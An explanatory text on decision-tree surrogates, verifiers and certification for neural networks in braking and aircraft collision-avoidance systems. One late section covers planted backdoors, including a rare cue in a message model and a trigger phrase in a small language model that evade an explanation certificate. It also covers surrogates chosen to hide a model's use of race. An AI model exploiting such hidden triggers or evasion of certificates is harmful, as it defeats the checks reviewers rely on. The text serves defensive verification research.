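The network and the tree disagreed on 3,874 of about 303,000 cases. These included all 90 faults that the network missed, so an engineer could have found them by examining only 1.3% of the data. Most disagreements were false alarms by the tree, and the network was wrong in about one in 28 disagreements.

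Deé-Lukács and colleagues then fitted readable rules to the cases where only the network was wrong. One rule describes a narrow range of oil temperatures and limits on two pressures. They suggest that experts assign a risk to each region the rules describe, so that a rare but dangerous error gets more attention than a frequent but harmless one.

Their tree learned from the correct labels, whereas a surrogate in a trace learns from the network's outputs. This helps the search, because a perfect imitation of the network would miss the same 90 faults, and comparing the two would reveal none of them. A tree fitted to the network can still expose errors if it is too simple to reproduce them. The 32-interval tree disagrees with the third braking network throughout the pocket, and a rule fitted to those disagreements would give the pocket's speeds and gaps almost exactly.

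The comparison still needs inputs from the pocket, so it works best with hazard-based sampling or an active search such as *DeepXplore*, which generates inputs on which several networks disagree. The comparison also can't find errors that both models make. In the metro data, the network and the tree shared 1,279 false alarms, over nine times as many errors as the comparison revealed, and Deé-Lukács and colleagues could identify them only because they had the correct labels.

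## Can agreement be proved for every input?

However many inputs an engineer samples, the surrogate and the network may still disagree on others. To rule this out, she can use a verifier, a program that proves statements about neural networks. She gives it the network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier proves that the condition holds for every input in the region, returns an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

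Decision trees suit this method because each leaf gives one answer for a whole box of inputs, defined by a range for each input variable. The engineer can run the verifier once per leaf to check whether the network gives the leaf's answer throughout the box. If every leaf passes, the network and the tree agree on every input.

### One leaf of the braking tree

In the tree with 32 speed intervals, the braking leaf for the highest speeds covers speeds from 38.75 to 40 m/s and gaps under 96.9 m. Suppose the network computes a score and brakes when the score is above zero. The engineer uses the verifier to try to prove that the score is above zero everywhere in this leaf's region. The proof fails, and the verifier returns a counterexample, such as a speed of 38.8 m/s and a gap of 96 m. At that speed, the network brakes only when the gap is below 94.1 m.

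If she lowers the threshold to 93.8 m, the proof succeeds. But the proof then fails for the neighbouring leaf, "don't brake from 93.8 m upwards", because the network does brake at 40 m/s with a gap of 95 m. No single threshold can make both leaves correct, since the network's boundary rises from 93.8 m to 100 m within the interval. She can solve this by giving each interval up to three leaves: "brake", "don't brake", and "undecided" for the strip that contains the boundary. With n intervals, the undecided strips cover 1/n of evenly spread inputs, or 3.1% for 32 intervals. On the other 96.9%, she can prove exact agreement. The requirement to brake above 39 m/s when the gap is under 90 m involves only inputs in decided leaves, so it also holds for the network.

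The same check detects the fault in the third braking network, which does not brake between 38 and 40 m/s when the gap is between 5 and 10 m. For the top leaf, the verifier would return a counterexample such as 39 m/s and 7 m, even if that combination rarely occurs in recorded driving.

A leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs only if each test in the tree uses a single network input. If a test uses a designed feature such as v² − 16d, or a weighted sum of inputs, the region has a curved or slanted edge. Engineers can sometimes handle such regions by adding layers that compute the feature to the network before they run the verifier.

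### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

Most verifiers are designed for ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier starts with the ranges that define the box and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If a neuron's sum is positive throughout the box, its output equals the sum, and if the sum is negative throughout, its output is zero, so the verifier can represent the neuron exactly in either case.

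Neurons whose sum can be positive or negative cause the difficulty. If the sum ranges from −2 to 3, the verifier can draw a straight line from an output of 0 at −2 to an output of 3 at 3, and assume only that the true output is on or below it. At a sum of 0, the line allows an output of up to 1.2, although the neuron outputs 0. These errors add up over the layers, so the final range for the score may include negative values even if the network brakes everywhere in the box.

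When that happens, the verifier splits the problem into one case where the neuron's sum is negative and one where it is positive. It can represent the neuron exactly in each case. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the best tools now converge on this combination of bounding and splitting, which they run on graphics processors.

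### What the proofs cost

Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons can produce a billion. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. One set of problems in the 2025 competition illustrates this difficulty by encoding logical formulas as small networks. Each network has an input that produces a certain output exactly when its formula can be made true. A tool that could verify every network quickly could therefore also decide quickly whether a formula can be made true, which is a famously hard problem. Three tools settled all 100 of these networks, whose formulas had at most 100 variables. Two others completed only 9 of the 50 proofs.

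Practical networks are often easier than the worst case. The next table gives results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each check | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | All states within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | A range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
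| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | One piece of a simpler model | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to one image | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor indicator of what a tool can prove about it. Each check on the networks with few inputs covers a large part of the input range, as a leaf of a surrogate would, whereas each check on the image networks covers only inputs close to one picture. In another set of problems, the networks recognise objects in a room while the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The success rates for the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers somewhat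 understate what the tools can prove, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets of problems, had removed cases that a simpler method could already prove.

The taxiing controller comes closest to a leaf-by-leaf comparison with a surrogate. It steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers approximated it with a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region, and had to show that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula:

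A·x + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

The tools proved this in 59 of the 60 checks and found a counterexample in the other. To reduce the inputs to four, the researchers placed an image generator in front of the controller. It produces a picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The proofs therefore cover every picture the generator can produce, but not every picture a real camera might take.

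An engineer can save time by looking for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, tried this at Airbus on a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft from 216 loads, testing whether slightly different loads could push a prediction outside set limits. A quick search found all the failures, which occurred at about 45% of 1,000 test points. Approximate bounds then proved that predictions stayed within the limits at many of the other points, which left few for the slow exact solver.

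Verifiers can also be wrong. One set of problems in the competition consisted of 50 false statements with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools returned "proofs" for 12 and 18 of them. On the CIFAR-100 problems, a tool called NNV returned proofs for 190 of 200 statements. At least 19 of these proofs must be wrong, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200 statements. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

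Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. Ducoffe (2022) warned in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that a property of the trained network may no longer hold once the network is installed on board. An engineer who relies on a proof in a safety case also needs evidence about the verifier and the installed version of the network.

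By 2026, the technique was available in ordinary engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* gives users of the company's 2026a release step-by-step instructions for running the ACAS Xu checks.

### Rewriting the network as a tree

Another way to get exact agreement is to convert the network into a tree instead of imitating it. Caglar Aytekin described such a conversion in 2022. In a ReLU network, each neuron effectively tests whether its sum is positive. Once the results of all these tests are known, the network's output is given by a single linear formula. A tree that applies the tests one after another and has the right formula at each leaf therefore gives exactly the same outputs as the network.

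The tree is usually far too large to read. A network with 20 neurons can have up to 2²⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, which means about a million leaves. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Pruning can remove the many impossible combinations, but the tree is still too large. Even a single layer of 300 neurons can divide a space with five inputs into about 20 billion regions.

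The conversion is more practical for a tiny network. Ten neurons in one layer divide the plane of speeds and gaps into at most 56 regions, fewer than the 64 leaves of the braking tree. But each test would still compare a weighted sum of speed and gap with a threshold, and a reviewer would have to work out what each sum means.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a trade-off between how interpretable a tree is and how well it generalises. It calculates how many samples an algorithm needs to extract a tree that, with high probability, rarely disagrees with the original model, but it does not guarantee exact agreement.

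### Rules that come with a proof

An engineer can also compute regions in which the network provably brakes, instead of checking an existing tree. The set of all inputs that lead to a given output is called the preimage of that output. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) approximate preimages with regions bounded by linear inequalities. Their program, PREMAP2, uses the same kind of bounds as a verifier. It finds a linear function that never exceeds the network's score, so the score must be positive wherever that function is positive.

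In the braking example, the line d = 2.5v − 25 touches the network's boundary at 20 m/s. As a local surrogate, it described the network only near that speed. But the boundary never drops below the line, because

v²/16 − (2.5v − 25) = (v − 20)²/16 ≥ 0

The rule "the network brakes if the gap is under 2.5v − 25" is therefore true at every speed. It covers 84% of the inputs on which the network brakes.

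PREMAP2 improves its approximation by splitting the problem and finding a new bound for each part. If the engineer splits the speed range at 20 m/s and uses lines that touch the boundary at 10 and 30 m/s, the two resulting rules together cover about 95% of the braking inputs. The rule for the higher speeds is that from 20 to 40 m/s, the network brakes if the gap is under 3.75v − 56.25. This limit is exactly 90 m at 39 m/s and rises with speed, so the rule is enough to prove the 90 m requirement.

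PREMAP2 took 0.8 seconds to cover 96% of the target inputs with seven regions for a small network that helps aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. On a harder control task, it reached only 47% after ten minutes, with over 1,400 regions. Björklund and colleagues also applied it to networks that recognise traffic signs, to find which patterns on a small patch of the image leave the answer unchanged. For a convolutional network, a common type for images, PREMAP2 reached its target of 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases.

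The proof applies to the regions but not to the percentages, which Björklund and colleagues estimate by sampling. With 2,000 samples, the uncertainty was usually less than one percentage point. The regions may also be hard for a reviewer to understand. For networks with many inputs, PREMAP2 splits on the sign of a neuron's sum instead of on an input such as speed, so a region's description may include "neuron 212 is active".

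A verified explanation gives a similar guarantee around a single input. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma and Urban (2026) start from an image and allow each pixel to change by a limited amount. Their algorithm, FaVeX, goes through the pixels and runs a verifier at each step. Some pixels are invariant, meaning no combination of allowed changes to them alters the network's answer. For others, the verifier finds a change that alters the answer when combined with changes to earlier pixels. The rest are unknown because the verifier ran out of time.

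The largest network in the experiments has 17 million parameters and 230,000 neurons. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, an average of 327 pixels were invariant, 207 could help change the answer, and 249 were unknown. Each explanation took 74 minutes, and the averages come from only three images. Verified explanations under an earlier definition, which has no category for unknown pixels, took four hours per image to compute and contained no answer-changing pixels.

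Such an explanation can help an engineer investigate an incident. It has no exceptions within the allowed changes, whereas an anchor may have exceptions anywhere inside its rule. But the explanation applies only to variations of one image, so the engineer can't use it to show that a car stops at every crossing.

### ACAS Xu: falling back on the table

In aviation, the readable model often exists before the neural network. ACAS Xu, for example, was designed as a lookup table that uses the distance to another aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds to select an advisory: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or continue without turning. The neural networks that compress this table occasionally produce different advisories.

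*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a hybrid that uses the networks only where they provably follow the table. The table's grid points divide the input space into boxes. A network passes in a box if every piece of advice it can give there is also the table's advice at one of the box's corners. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advice, so the network must give that advice throughout the box to pass.

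With all variables free, there would be about 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues therefore fixed both aircraft's speeds at values that are usually the worst case and considered only turns, which left 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate tool processed these in about a quarter of an hour. Exact tools then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes it had left undecided.

The aircraft carries a list of the failed boxes and the part of the table that covers them. Before each decision, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in a failed box. If it does, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network. For networks from earlier work, the list took up 974 kB, which at 24 bytes per box is about 40,000 boxes. For two new designs, it took up about 4 kB, or about 170 boxes.

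Training can also make proofs faster. Ducoffe reports that complete verification over 304,000 ACAS Xu boxes took 198 hours for one network and less than four and a half hours for another, which was apparently trained adversarially.

The hybrid makes an incomplete proof usable, because it never uses the network in regions the proof doesn't cover. Engineers could do the same with the braking tree by using a simple hand-written rule in its undecided strips. But the proof for ACAS Xu relies on the assumption about speeds. Damour and colleagues also added simulated encounters to their evidence, partly because a neural network offers no traceability.

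### Braking distance: erring on the safe side

Airbus researchers studied networks that estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. Authorities have validated physical models for this, but these are too slow and large to run on board. A network can imitate such a model, which makes it a surrogate in the aviation sense. The crew may give up a usable runway if the network overestimates the distance, or run off the end if it underestimates.

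*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, by Ducoffe and two colleagues, defines safety as overestimating the reference model with high probability. Engineers train the network, compare it with the reference model on a separate calibration set, and add its largest underestimate on that set to every prediction.

Ducoffe reports results with 544,000 training samples and 181,000 each for calibration and testing. Before the shift, the networks underestimated the distance in more than half of cases. After the shift, they did so in at most one test case in 100,000. The guaranteed bound on this rate was weaker, at 4 in 10,000, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. It also holds for every shift at once, so engineers can choose the shift after seeing the calibration data.

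This reduced accuracy. The mean squared error rose from between 5 and 6 to at least 94, so the typical error roughly quadrupled. A guarantee for every input reduced accuracy far more. On an industrial dataset, an ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3, while a network trained by the method of Gauffriau and colleagues, which provides such a guarantee for monotonic functions, had a typical error of 446. An estimate that pessimistic would probably rule out many usable runways.

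### Why not verify the requirement directly?

A verifier can prove the 90 m requirement directly in one run. Proving that the network agrees with the tree where the requirement applies establishes the same thing, but an engineer must first extract the tree and then prove agreement on dozens of leaves. This is far more work, so the surrogate seems redundant.

The objection is correct for a requirement this precise. But most high-level requirements, such as "stop before hitting an obstacle", are not written in terms of the network's inputs, so a verifier cannot check them. A surrogate can supply the missing low-level requirements. For example, "between 38.75 and 40 m/s, brake if the gap is under 93.8 m" counts as a low-level requirement because a programmer could implement it without further information. A reviewer can compare this rule with the high-level requirement, and a verifier can check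 the network against it.

Researchers have long used verifiers to check ten general properties of the ACAS Xu networks directly. Damour and colleagues consider these properties insufficient for certification because nobody has explicitly linked them to the official standard for the system. They instead treat the system's lookup table as the requirement, since it specifies the permitted advice in every situation.

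Checking a complete set of leaves also reveals behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Suppose the braking network also brakes between 15 and 16 m/s when the gap is between 70 and 71 m. If no requirement mentions needless braking, every direct check will pass. But the check on the "don't brake" leaf covering those speeds and gaps will fail, and the verifier will return an example.

Other requirements are quicker to check on the tree than on the network. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) cites a tree extracted from a network that plays the video game Pong. A standard solver proved properties of the tree within seconds, but the network was much harder to verify.

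This defence of surrogates works best when the inputs are quantities such as speed and distance. For a network that processes camera images, a box of pixel values contains only slight variations of one picture, and no manageable list of boxes describes what a pedestrian looks like. Aravantinos and Diehl's argument that such tasks have no low-level requirements still holds.

The proof can also be circular. If an engineer adopts an extracted tree as the specification, the network will meet it by construction, mistakes included. The ACAS Xu table avoids this problem because it predates the networks, and authorities had already accepted it. With an extracted tree, a reviewer has to check each leaf against the high-level requirement before the proof can count as evidence. If she corrects a wrong leaf, the verifier will return inputs on which the network breaks the corrected rule, and the developers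 will have to retrain the network.

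## Can a faithful surrogate still mislead a reviewer?

A surrogate can match a network on every test case and still give a reviewer the wrong reason for what the network does. This can happen whenever two input variables carry the same information, because a rule based on one gives the same answers as a rule based on the other.

Suppose a new braking network receives gap measurements from a radar and a camera, and has learned to ignore the radar. At 20 m/s, it brakes when the camera measures a gap under 25 m. An engineer extracts two trees from the network. Tree A tests the camera's measurement and tree B tests the radar's. In all her recorded driving, the two sensors agree.

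| Situation at 20 m/s | Radar gap | Camera gap | Network | Tree A (camera) | Tree B (radar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 10 m | 10 m | brake | brake | brake |
| Recorded | 24 m | 24 m | brake | brake | brake |
| Recorded | 26 m | 26 m | don't brake | don't brake | don't brake |
| Recorded | 60 m | 60 m | don't brake | don't brake | don't brake |
| Low sun blinds the camera | 10 m | 60 m | don't brake | don't brake | brake |

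Both trees have a fidelity of 100% on the recorded inputs. Suppose the car must also brake for obstacles when low sun blinds the camera. A reviewer given tree B would trace this requirement to the radar test and approve it, but the car would not brake. With tree A, she would have seen the problem at once.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even at perfect fidelity, using two inputs that are always equal. They also cover inputs that are only roughly interchangeable. Suppose users don't want a model to rely on a certain input, such as a defendant's race. A readable surrogate can then leave that input out and still disagree with the model on at most

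D + 2R + A

of cases. D is the disagreement of the best surrogate that may use any input. R is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute that does without the unwanted input, so R is small if other inputs reveal nearly the same information. A is the extra disagreement that arises when a surrogate of that substitute also has to avoid the unwanted input. If D and R are both 1% and A is 0.5%, the total is 3.5%, so a surrogate that hides the unwanted input has a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

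The engineer can tell trees A and B apart by running the network on inputs where the sensors disagree, even if they never disagreed in her recordings. A leaf-by-leaf proof would also fail for tree B, because its braking leaf includes every possible camera reading and a verifier would return a counterexample like the last row of the table. If a surrogate and a network agree on every combination of inputs, including impossible ones, they must depend on the same inputs.

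Two explanations are much harder to tell apart when the network works on images. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training pictures are on zebra crossings, a surrogate that refers to upright figures and one that refers to white stripes may match the network equally well. To tell which is right, somebody has to find or generate pictures of pedestrians away from crossings.

### A different tree each time

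Even without correlated inputs, an engineer who repeats an extraction may get a different tree. If two tests score almost equally well at a node, the choice between them is a matter of chance, and every node below depends on that choice.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often this happens. For each of eight datasets, they trained one random forest and extracted 100 six-layer trees from it, varying only the randomly generated inputs. On five of the datasets, no two trees were the same, and on the other three there were 70, 93 and 99 different trees. Yet the trees matched their forests about equally well, on roughly 80% of cases or more. When the algorithm could generate up to 500,000 inputs for each split, each dataset still produced between 4 and 41 different trees, with much the same fidelity.

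How many inputs an engineer needs depends on how close the competition is. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, estimate that a second sample will favour the same one of two candidate surrogates with 95% probability if the sample size is at least

n = 2 × 1.645² × σ²/d²

Here d is the difference between the two surrogates' average errors, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across inputs. If one tree disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs and another on 6%, and they never err on the same input, the engineer needs about 6,000 inputs. If the rates are 5% and 5.1%, she needs about 550,000. It hardly matters for fidelity which of two such similar trees she gets, but a trace link to a branch of one tree is useless if the next extraction produces the other.

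The same paper compares three kinds of surrogate for random forests trained on two breast cancer datasets. The table shows the share of 100 extractions that produced the most common result. Results count as the same if they differ only in a tree's thresholds or a formula's coefficients.

| Surrogate | Mammograms, 1,000 inputs | Mammograms, up to 100,000 | Cell images, 1,000 inputs | Cell images, up to 100,000 |
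|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with three levels of tests | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| List of up to three rules | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

The most common result from small samples may be the wrong one to trust. With 1,000 inputs, the most common rule list for mammograms began with an ill-defined margin in patients aged 60 or over. With larger samples, that list appeared once in 100 extractions, and 94 produced one that began with an irregular shape.

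These surrogates are tiny, and larger ones are harder to stabilise because there are many more candidates to choose from. All of these measurements come from random forests, but the algorithms use only the model's outputs, so the same problem probably occurs with neural networks.

Two trees can also look different and still divide the inputs in nearly the same way. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares regions instead of rules. It uses the Rand index, which is the share of input pairs that both trees put in one leaf or both trees separate. This measure is misleading for large trees. Two unrelated trees with 64 equally large leaves each would score about 97%, because both separate almost every pair. To find out whether trace links are still valid, an engineer needs to compare the trees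 leaf by leaf.

### When developers retrain the network

Larger samples can't stabilise a surrogate if the network changes. Developers retrain networks to correct faults or add new data, and many different networks can perform the same task about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error, and notes that two of them may have different explanations for the same prediction. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) trains the same architecture repeatedly and distinguishes models that give different predictions from models that rely on different inputs.

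An old surrogate may therefore describe a new network poorly. Mason-Williams and colleagues' independently trained networks disagreed with each other on 15.3% of inputs in a test on small photographs. At that rate, a surrogate that agrees with the first network on 99% of inputs will agree with the second on only 83.7% to 85.7%. *Approximation Trees* does not establish how much the extracted tree changes when the model is retrained, but trees from two different models are unlikely to be more similar than trees from the same model.

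A new tree breaks the trace links to the old one. The 90 m requirement, for example, traces to the branch for speeds from 38.75 to 40 m/s. After retraining, the algorithm might produce a tree that tests the gap first and divides the speeds differently. That branch would no longer exist, and a reviewer would have to find which new branches serve the requirement. A link to "leaf 64" would be worse, because the new tree may have a leaf 64 that covers completely different inputs.

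An engineer can avoid much of this by fixing the tree's layout in advance. In the braking tree, the engineer chose 32 equal speed intervals, so a new extraction would change only the gap thresholds, and every link would still lead to the right speeds. She can also keep the old tree and check it against the new network with a verifier. Links to leaves that pass remain valid, and each leaf that fails shows where the new network departs from the behaviour the reviewer approved.

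### Which surrogates do people trust?

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people can be misled in practice, using a model that advises judges on bail by predicting whether defendants will flee or commit another crime if released. They first showed 47 law students the 37 inputs in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and asked which ones such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court, and were most opposed to it using race and gender.

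They then built a model that used the unwanted inputs, race and gender, and neither of the two wanted ones. The model consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show it to participants directly. They extracted three surrogates from it with similar fidelity. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

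| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and both wanted inputs | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with both wanted inputs, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Participants knew that the explanations showed only correlations, but their comments suggest that they judged the model mainly by whether race and gender appeared. With only about ten people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The most faithful surrogate was the least trusted of the three, so a high fidelity score alone did not persuade people.

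The six remaining students could explore several explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that this remedy works, but the result fits the sensor example, where the reviewer needed an input for which the two trees give different outputs.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a developer can select a high-fidelity surrogate that makes a model look fairer than it is. An assessor can guard against this by extracting a surrogate independently, or by asking the developer how many surrogates they extracted and why they chose this one.

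### Do readable models help people notice mistakes?

People may overlook errors even when an explanation is completely accurate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total, none of them chosen for expertise. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula had either two or eight inputs.

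People who saw the two-input formula were better at working out what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people given a hidden eight-input formula. Most would have done better by simply adopting the predictions.

The more relevant result for a safety reviewer is that participants who could see the formula corrected one of its large errors less than those who couldn't. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This result appeared in the first, second and fourth experiments. Unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause, because the second experiment used prices a tenth as high.

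There was no such difference in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible formula had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they added a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a clear disadvantage.

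These participants judged individual predictions, whereas a safety reviewer compares rules with requirements, so the results don't transfer directly. They do suggest an easy precaution. Before reading a branch, the reviewer could write down what the car should do at the speeds and gaps it covers. The engineer could also mark branches that cover unusual situations, such as a gap of 7 m at 39 m/s.

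Neither the law students nor the online participants were professional safety assessors, who may be more sceptical or better at spotting gaps in an argument. There seems to be little or no published research that tests such assessors with surrogates.

### Certifying the explanation as well

A thorough audit can find many faults without looking inside a model. Liu and Yang deliberately reversed the effect of one patient characteristic in eight of their stroke models. Their language model found seven of these flaws in all three of its attempts, including one that affected just 1% of patients. It missed the eighth every time. That flaw changed predictions for 18% of patients, but by less on average than any of the others.

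Liu and Yang did not design these flaws to escape detection. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), under standard cryptographic assumptions, a reviewer cannot find some planted faults by querying the model and, for certain learning algorithms, cannot find them even with full access to it.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) argues that assessors should certify explanations as well as predictions. It calls a certificate, such as accuracy, "prediction-side" if an assessor can compute it from the inputs, correct labels and model outputs in the certification data. The paper proves that a sound model and a compromised one can be identical on every such certificate and still behave differently in use.

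The proof relies on an input that is always zero in the certification data. In the braking example, this could be a rain sensor, if the engineer recorded all her data on dry roads. The sound network ignores the sensor, while the compromised one stops braking when the sensor detects rain. On dry roads, the two networks give identical outputs, so any calculation based on those outputs gives the same result for both.

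Shakhovska and colleagues' explanation certificate uses the network's internal structure instead. It measures how strongly a small change in each input would affect the network's score and collects these sensitivities in a profile φ. It then compares the profile with a reference φ₀:

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

S is 0 if the profiles have the same proportions, and the certificate requires it to be at most 0.20. Suppose the sound network's sensitivities to speed, gap and rain are (3, −4, 0) in suitable units, and the compromised network's are (3, −4, −12). The cosine is 25/(5 × 13) ≈ 0.38, so S is about 0.62 and the compromised network fails.

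In practice, the certificate was less decisive. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a model to predict which Telegram messages would be widely forwarded, and planted a rare cue in some of the training messages. As they planted more cues, the cue made the model misjudge a larger share of other messages, rising from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on data that included the cue improved from 73% to 89%, so it did not reveal the attack. S rose with the number of planted cues, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the limit of 0.20. Sound models trained on only 300 messages reached 0.33.

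The certificate missed the fault completely in a test with a small language model. None of the texts used to calculate the profile contained the planted phrase, so the profile showed no sign of it. The same could happen with the rain sensor if the network responded to it only above a certain level, because the network's sensitivity to the sensor on dry roads would then be zero.

The certificate also needs a trustworthy reference, because it can detect that a network's sensitivities have changed but not that they were wrong from the start. After retraining, a sound network may fail the comparison because it relies on different inputs from its equally accurate predecessor.

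The result does not make surrogates more trustworthy. Shakhovska and colleagues certify the model's own sensitivities and mention surrogates only as simpler fallback models for when conditions deteriorate. By their definition, a surrogate's fidelity on the certification data is a prediction-side measure, because the engineer calculates it from inputs and outputs. If she extracts a tree from each of the two braking networks using the same dry-road inputs, she will get the same tree both times, with the same fidelity.

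However, the theorem covers only evidence from the certification data. An engineer who can choose her own test cases can switch the rain sensor on and see that the compromised network no longer brakes. This is easy with three input variables, but with thousands she may never try the combination that exposes the failure. A verifier uses the network's weights to check the sensor's whole range, so it would reject the tree's braking leaves for the compromised network and return a rainy input as the counterexample.

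## If the surrogate is good enough, why not deploy it instead?

The reviewer reads the tree but the car runs the network, so the engineer has to show that the two behave alike. If the car ran the tree, the engineer could skip that step.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, extends this observation into a general argument against explaining one model with another. If an explanation always gave the same answers as the network, nobody would need the network, and wherever its answers differ, it is wrong about the network. Rudin considers even 90% agreement too low, because a user can't tell whether the case at hand belongs to the other 10%. She adds that a developer who supplies an explanation must debug two models instead of one. She recommends building a readable model from the start.

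Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The example is evidence that a model's complexity can be pointless, but it isn't evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is a model that experts designed by hand.

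### Is the network worth keeping?

An engineer sometimes knows where the surrogate's errors are, and the surrogate can then serve as evidence despite the other 10%. For example, the braking tree with lowered thresholds is wrong about the network only where the network brakes and the tree doesn't, so it still supports the 90 m requirement.

Philosophers have defended approximate explanations on similar grounds. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to idealised scientific models, which help people understand the world despite being partly false, as long as users know where the models are wrong. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, set a weaker condition. They cite an experiment in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the radiologists could see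 which parts of an X-ray had influenced the AI. But a radiologist can look at the X-ray herself and overrule the AI, whereas a safety assessor approves the product in advance and won't be there when it makes a mistake, so she needs to know where the explanation is wrong.

The reason usually given for running the network in the car instead of the surrogate is accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful on their own, as age and speed are. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

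Later comparisons mostly support Rudin, with exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets, using a score with a maximum of 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Decision trees scored 0.009 to 0.048 below a plain neural network on six datasets, but 0.184 below it on the seventh. On one dataset, a simple weighted sum of the inputs beat the network. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. That fits Rudin's concession that readable models take more effort to build.

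She is plainly right about the braking network, because the formula d < v²/16 does the same job in one line. The harder cases are controllers for which nobody knows such a formula.

### How VIPER trains a tree to act

A decision tree that controls a car affects its own future inputs. If it brakes slightly later than the network would, the car gets closer to the one ahead than it ever would under the network's control. Recordings of only the network's driving would contain no examples of what to do there, so the tree's small errors could grow into large ones.

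Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed VIPER to deal with this. It works in rounds:

1. Let a controller run and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Run the network on each of these states to find the action it would take, and add the results to all earlier records.
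3. Draw a training set from the records, picking states with a high weight more often.
4. Fit a new tree to that set.
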